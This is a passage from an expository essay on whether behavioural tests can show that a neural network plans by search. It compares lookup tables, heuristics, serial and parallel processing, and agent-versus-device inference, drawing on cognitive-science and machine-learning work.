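Now suppose the computer adds 2*n* − *n* at the end instead of *n*. It still gives the same output as before for every input, but it takes extra steps. Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they always give the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and follow each other in the same order. The two formulas are only weakly equivalent, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart on any input.

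A behavioural equivalence class is the set of all mechanisms that give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. For the inputs 1 to 5, copying and both formulas belong to one class. Adding the input 6 removes copying from it. Recording more about each output can also split a class, so a tester who timed the computer might tell the two formulas apart.

Moore proved a general version of the first two steps in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His experimenter can press a machine's keys and record its outputs but cannot open it. For any machine and any finite experiment, another machine would have produced the same record, although a further experiment would tell them apart. Copying the original and adding a counter that changes the copy's behaviour after the last recorded key press produces one such machine.

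A limit on the size of the machines rules out this trick. If two machines with at most *n* internal states each can be told apart, a sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 key presses is enough to distinguish them. For ten states, that is 19 presses. The limit doesn't help with neural networks, which have far too many states. On a 10 by 10 board, the Sokoban network's memory holds 96 channels of 100 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that allows 2^307,200 states.

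### A table and a translation

The third step needs a rival that does not search, and *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes one. Block was criticising a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The programmers of Block's machine store every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with the stored conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

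Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute does not arise for search, because search is defined by the process itself. A program that played chess from a table with a good move for every position would not search during play, even if its makers had used a search to fill in the table.

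Another well-known argument does not support the third step, though it seems to. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a form like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that behaviour could not settle the question, because two systems that store information differently can behave the same way if they also process it differently.

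Suppose a system encodes what it sees, changes the encoded state by a process *T*, and turns the result into a response by a process *D*. Let *f* translate each of its states into another code without losing anything, so that *f*⁻¹ translates it back. A system using the other code can then produce the same responses with the processes

*T*\* = *f* *T* *f*⁻¹ and *D*\* = *D* *f*⁻¹

Read from right to left, *T*\* translates the state back into the original code, applies *T* and translates the result into the new code. The response times can also match if the new system runs fast enough to make up for the time spent translating.

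In Anderson's example, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. Another stores a list of lines with their lengths and angles, and changes a number for the letter's tilt in equally small steps. Both need more steps for a greater tilt. The second model also shows that a process translated to a different representation can be simple, since this model never has to reconstruct the grid.

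Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. No such function exists if one theory discards information that another keeps.

Even if Anderson was right about images, his proof does not supply a heuristic that imitates a search. Suppose the original system generates three routes, predicts where each leads and compares the results. The translated system also generates, predicts and compares, but in another code, because each of its steps corresponds to a step of the original. In Buller's terms, the two systems are strongly equivalent. The proof therefore implies that we may be unable to tell from behaviour whether a network stores its plan as a map or a list, which is a different question from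 whether it searches.

Anderson also pointed out that a model can be worth testing even if other models make the same predictions, because a result that refutes one of them also refutes the others.

### Simpler processes that reproduce planning

Block's table is imaginary, but real systems without explicit search can also perform almost as well as systems that have it. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved 95.4% of their puzzles. AlphaZero, which searches, solved 95.6% when it ran 400 simulations before each move. A tester who saw only these scores could not tell which player had an explicit search.

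In a tournament, AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher than the network's, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73% against it, counting draws as half. But search was not the only difference between the two players. AlphaZero receives the history of the game, whereas the network's input is little more than the current position. The network therefore can't detect that a position has occurred before, and a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The two systems were also trained differently.

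Ruoss and colleagues also built two kinds of player, one with no search outside its network and one that searches one move deep. In the first, a network rates each legal move directly. In the second, a program works out the position after each legal move, a network rates that position for the opponent, and the program picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If both networks predicted perfectly, the two players would choose the same moves, apart from ties, because a move is worth as much as the position it leads to.

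Psychologists face the same problem with the two-step task, which they use to distinguish planning from habit. On each trial, the subject chooses left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right to room B, but sometimes, say 30% of the time, the choice leads to the other room. Each room gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. Suppose a subject goes left, ends up in room B and finds a reward there. A learner that just repeats rewarded choices will go left again, while a planner will go right, because right is more likely to lead to room B.

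The table shows what each kind of subject tends to choose after going left, if both rooms had seemed equally good before. The last column is for a fixed rule, which is to go left after a reward in room A or no reward in room B, and right otherwise.

| Result of going left | Repeats rewarded choices | Planner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, reward | Left | Left | Left |
| Room A, no reward | Right | Right | Right |
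| Room B, reward | Left | Right | Right |
| Room B, no reward | Right | Left | Left |

The fixed rule matches the planner in every row but never predicts where a choice will lead. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in their 2015 paper *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that strategies of this kind can look like planning, even under more sophisticated analyses than a comparison of successive trials. Long training increases the risk of mistaking one for the other, because it gives a subject time to learn that the place of the last reward predicts which choice is good. If an experimenter swapped the rooms that left and right usually lead to, the fixed rule would fail, but so would a planner until it had learned the change.

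Studies of animals have a similar weakness. In one experiment, apes saved tools that they could use hours later to get food, and in another, ravens did much the same. Researchers took both results as signs of flexible planning. Lind, in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, published in 2018, simulated the two experiments with a model that learns only from what follows each action. When the simulated animal responds to an object *S* and then encounters *S*′, the model moves the strength of that response towards

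*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′)

where *u* is the built-in value of *S*′, such as the value of food, and *w* is its learned value. It moves the learned value of *S* towards the same sum. Once using a tool has led to food often enough, the tool itself becomes valuable, and the simulated animal takes it even when the box it opens is out of sight.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies. Lind concluded only that associative learning might account for them completely, but the general argument needs only that possibility. These rivals also support the third step better than Block's table does, because they are small and a brain or a network could plausibly learn them.

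### How size limits exclude some rivals

Block estimated that his machine would need about 10^1500 stored conversations, assuming 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation of 100 sentences. The machine needs to store only one reply to each of the judge's 50 remarks, which reduces the number to about 10^750. By a common estimate, the observable universe can hold about 10^120 bits, so the table would exceed that limit after about eight of the judge's remarks.

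Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that a smaller version might be feasible, since most people perform imperfectly in long conversations. It could use a vocabulary of 850 words and combine a small table with the tricks of early chat programs.

Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that physical limits on storage affect what a test can show. If a machine passes a test so long that it could not store the required table of answers, it must be doing something other than looking them up. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson focuses on how the table grows. Its size multiplies with every extra exchange, so he asks whether a program can keep passing as the conversation lengthens without its resources growing exponentially.

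For a particular network, one can do this calculation exactly. Take star graphs with five arms of five points each and the same 26 labels every time. There are 26! ways to place the labels. Dividing by 5! allows for the arms' having no order, and multiplying by 5 allows for the choice of goal:

26! / 5! × 5 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 problems

This leaves out the order in which the input lists the links. Recording which of five first points is correct takes about 2.3 bits, so a full table needs about 4 × 10^25 bits. A network with 1.6 million parameters, each 32 bits, holds about 5 × 10^7 bits.

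Xu and colleagues' small transformer, which has this many parameters, never learned graphs of that size, but it was perfect on graphs with five arms of three points. With 16 fixed labels, these smaller graphs allow about 8.7 × 10^11 problems, and a table of all the answers would still be some 40,000 times too large for the network. If the network stored as many answers as would fit, it would contain the answers to about 0.003% of the problems, and its answers to the rest would be guesses.

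This rules out a full table, but not a compact method that does not search. Tracing back from the goal, as the transformer probably does, takes only a few lines of code and solves every star graph. Size limits therefore exclude only the crudest alternatives to search, not the ones most likely to arise in training.

### Using effort as evidence

The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn proposed comparing how a system's effort changes from one problem to another, which he called relative complexity evidence. Two systems can give the same answers but need different amounts of work. For example, a step-by-step search must examine many more positions as depth increases, while a table always needs one look-up.

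The corridor experiment provides this kind of evidence. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban network took more thinking steps when the corridors were longer. Such evidence is much harder to get from an ordinary policy network. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network puts every position through the same 16 layers, so a mate in one takes as long as a mate in five.

Buller objected that, when the system is a brain, relative complexity evidence can favour one theory of mental computation over another only on the further assumption that each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Such theories describe a series of steps, but a stopwatch times physical events. Without that correspondence, the same step could be a different physical process each time, and nothing would determine how long it should take.

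An artificial network largely avoids this problem, because researchers can count its rounds, which all use the same weights. The counts also limit Anderson's freedom to speed up a rival system, since the rival must finish its work within the same number of layers and rounds. However, researchers cannot tell from the counts what the network does in each round.

Timing can also mislead. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, reviewed decades of attempts to determine whether people process items one at a time or all at once. In an experiment by Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. Their response times rose linearly with the list's length, and many psychologists took this as proof that people check the digits one by one.

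Townsend explained that a parallel process with limited capacity can produce the same straight-line rise in response time with number of items as a serial process. Suppose one item takes 50 milliseconds on average at full speed, and processing times follow an exponential distribution, so an item's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running. A serial process then takes 200 milliseconds on average for four items. A parallel process that divides its capacity equally among the four runs each at a quarter of full speed, but any of them may finish first, so the average wait for the first is still 50 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the whole capacity, so the average wait for the next is also 50 milliseconds, and the same holds for the last two. The total therefore also averages 200 milliseconds, with the same spread around that average.

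If response times do not rise with the number of items, processing is probably parallel. A rise is less informative because it shows only that capacity is limited. Similarly, if a network needs more thinking steps when a problem has more branches, it may be examining the branches one at a time or all together with limited memory.

One better-designed test can tell a serial process from most parallel ones. It fills a display with targets, so that a person can respond as soon as they recognise any of them. A serial process should take equally long however many targets there are, while most parallel processes should speed up, because the fastest of several recognitions usually finishes sooner than a single one would. The parallel process described above is an exception. With four targets, it processes each at a quarter of full speed, so the first recognition still takes 50 milliseconds on average.

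Another approach is to interrupt the process, which should leave at most one item partly processed if it is serial but may leave several if it is parallel. Researchers could interrupt a recurrent network by making it act after one thinking step, then two, and so on, and recording the probability it gives to every legal move each time. The probabilities of bad moves should fall one after another if the network searches one line at a time, whereas several should fall together if it searches in parallel. As with the Sudoku networks, the researchers would need to examine each puzzle separately.

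In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. Researchers must also consider when the process stops, whether the items affect one another and how much capacity the process has. Townsend had earlier warned that even a successful test's result usually applies only to the conditions tested, because a small change in them may change how people process the items. In one line of research, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially.

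Anderson suggested using parsimony, efficiency and physiological evidence to choose between mechanisms that behaviour and timing cannot distinguish. Buller doubted that simplicity was a safe guide, because brains can be inefficient. In Sternberg's experiment, response times did not depend on the digit's position in the list, which suggested to Buller that people keep checking after they have found it. Townsend's analysis undermines the assumption that they check the digits one by one, but Buller's warning still applies, to networks as well as brains. Leela's network, for example, sometimes finds the winning move and then discards it, a step that the simplest account of its play would leave out.

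### What behaviour reveals about models and goals

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025, in *General Agents Need World Models*, that the behaviour of some agents reveals an approximate model of how their environment responds to actions. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent, in an environment with a finite number of fully visible states. The model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. There is no such guarantee for agents that manage only one-step goals.

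The proof gives a way to extract the model. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve either by having the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses or by having it open more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which it is attempting. If its preference switches when *k* is about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

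However, the proof uses only the agent's choices. An enormous table that listed a good action for every state and goal would yield the same model without predicting anything. So could a heuristic that had encoded the effects of many past actions. The theorem therefore shows that a capable, flexible agent must carry information about its environment, which a search would need, but not that the agent uses this information to compare possible futures. The method also requires an agent that accepts new goals, so it can't be applied to a chess network trained only to win.

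Behaviour can also provide evidence about goals. In *Agents and Devices*, from 2018, Orseau and colleagues compared two ways to describe a system. A device is described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. For an observed path, the odds that the system is an agent rather than a device are

[P(agent) / P(device)] × [Σ *w*_g P(path | goal *g*) / Σ *w*_d P(path | device *d*)]

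The first ratio is the prior odds. Each sum averages over all the candidate goals or devices, weighted by how plausible each one was at the start (*w*). Langosco and colleagues used this approach to judge whether their agents' paths were goal-directed.

The choice of candidates can change the result greatly. Suppose a system takes 12 steps through an open grid, each bringing it closer to the top right corner. If there are 100 equally plausible goals, and an agent seeking that corner would make each observed move with probability 0.8, the agent description gives the path a probability of about 0.01 × 0.8^12, or 0.0007. If the only devices considered have an arrow in each square pointing in one of four random directions, the device description gives the path a probability of 0.25^12, or 0.00000006. With equal prior odds, the agent description is then favoured by more than 10,000 to 1.

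The odds fall if the comparison also includes a device that tends to move towards the top right as reliably as the agent does. They fall to about 10 to 1 if the device has a weight of 1 in 1,000, and to even if its weight is 1 in 100, although the path has not changed. A comparison that leaves out good heuristics will therefore overstate the evidence for an agent.

Even overwhelming odds that a system is an agent would not show that it searches, because a lookup table of the best moves towards a goal would also count as an agent. The same method could compare search with heuristics if each description specified a process, including the errors it would make and how it would respond to extra computing time. The result would still depend on which heuristics the researcher thought to include.

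### When the difference might not matter

Writers disagree about whether it matters which of two mechanisms a system uses if both produce the same output for every relevant input. Anderson thought it made no difference when the systems' steps correspond one to one. Flanagan was willing to accept every equivalent description of a computer program as a genuine explanation of its behaviour. Buller objected that these descriptions make incompatible claims about what happens inside the computer, so at most one can be true.

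The reply is right for some practical purposes. Someone who will only need to solve mazes without loops has no reason to care whether a network searches or fills dead ends. But people rarely know in advance which inputs will be relevant, and testing DT-Net only on larger mazes would never have exposed the difference.

Agreement on a random sample doesn't rule out rare disagreements. If a network and a search choose the same move on 1,000 randomly chosen problems, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of problems from the same source, since 0.997^1000 is about 5%. That still allows up to about 3,000 disagreements in a million problems. The sample sets no limit for problems from another source, and a heuristic is likely to err more often on problems unlike those it was trained on.

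Two mechanisms that agree on every input may also respond differently when someone modifies them. Changing the value a search gives to one outcome can alter its choices wherever that outcome is within reach, while a lookup table would need a new entry for each affected situation. Taufeeque and colleagues extended the Sokoban network's range by strengthening a signal that faded as its plans grew, a repair they could find only because they knew how the network built its plans.
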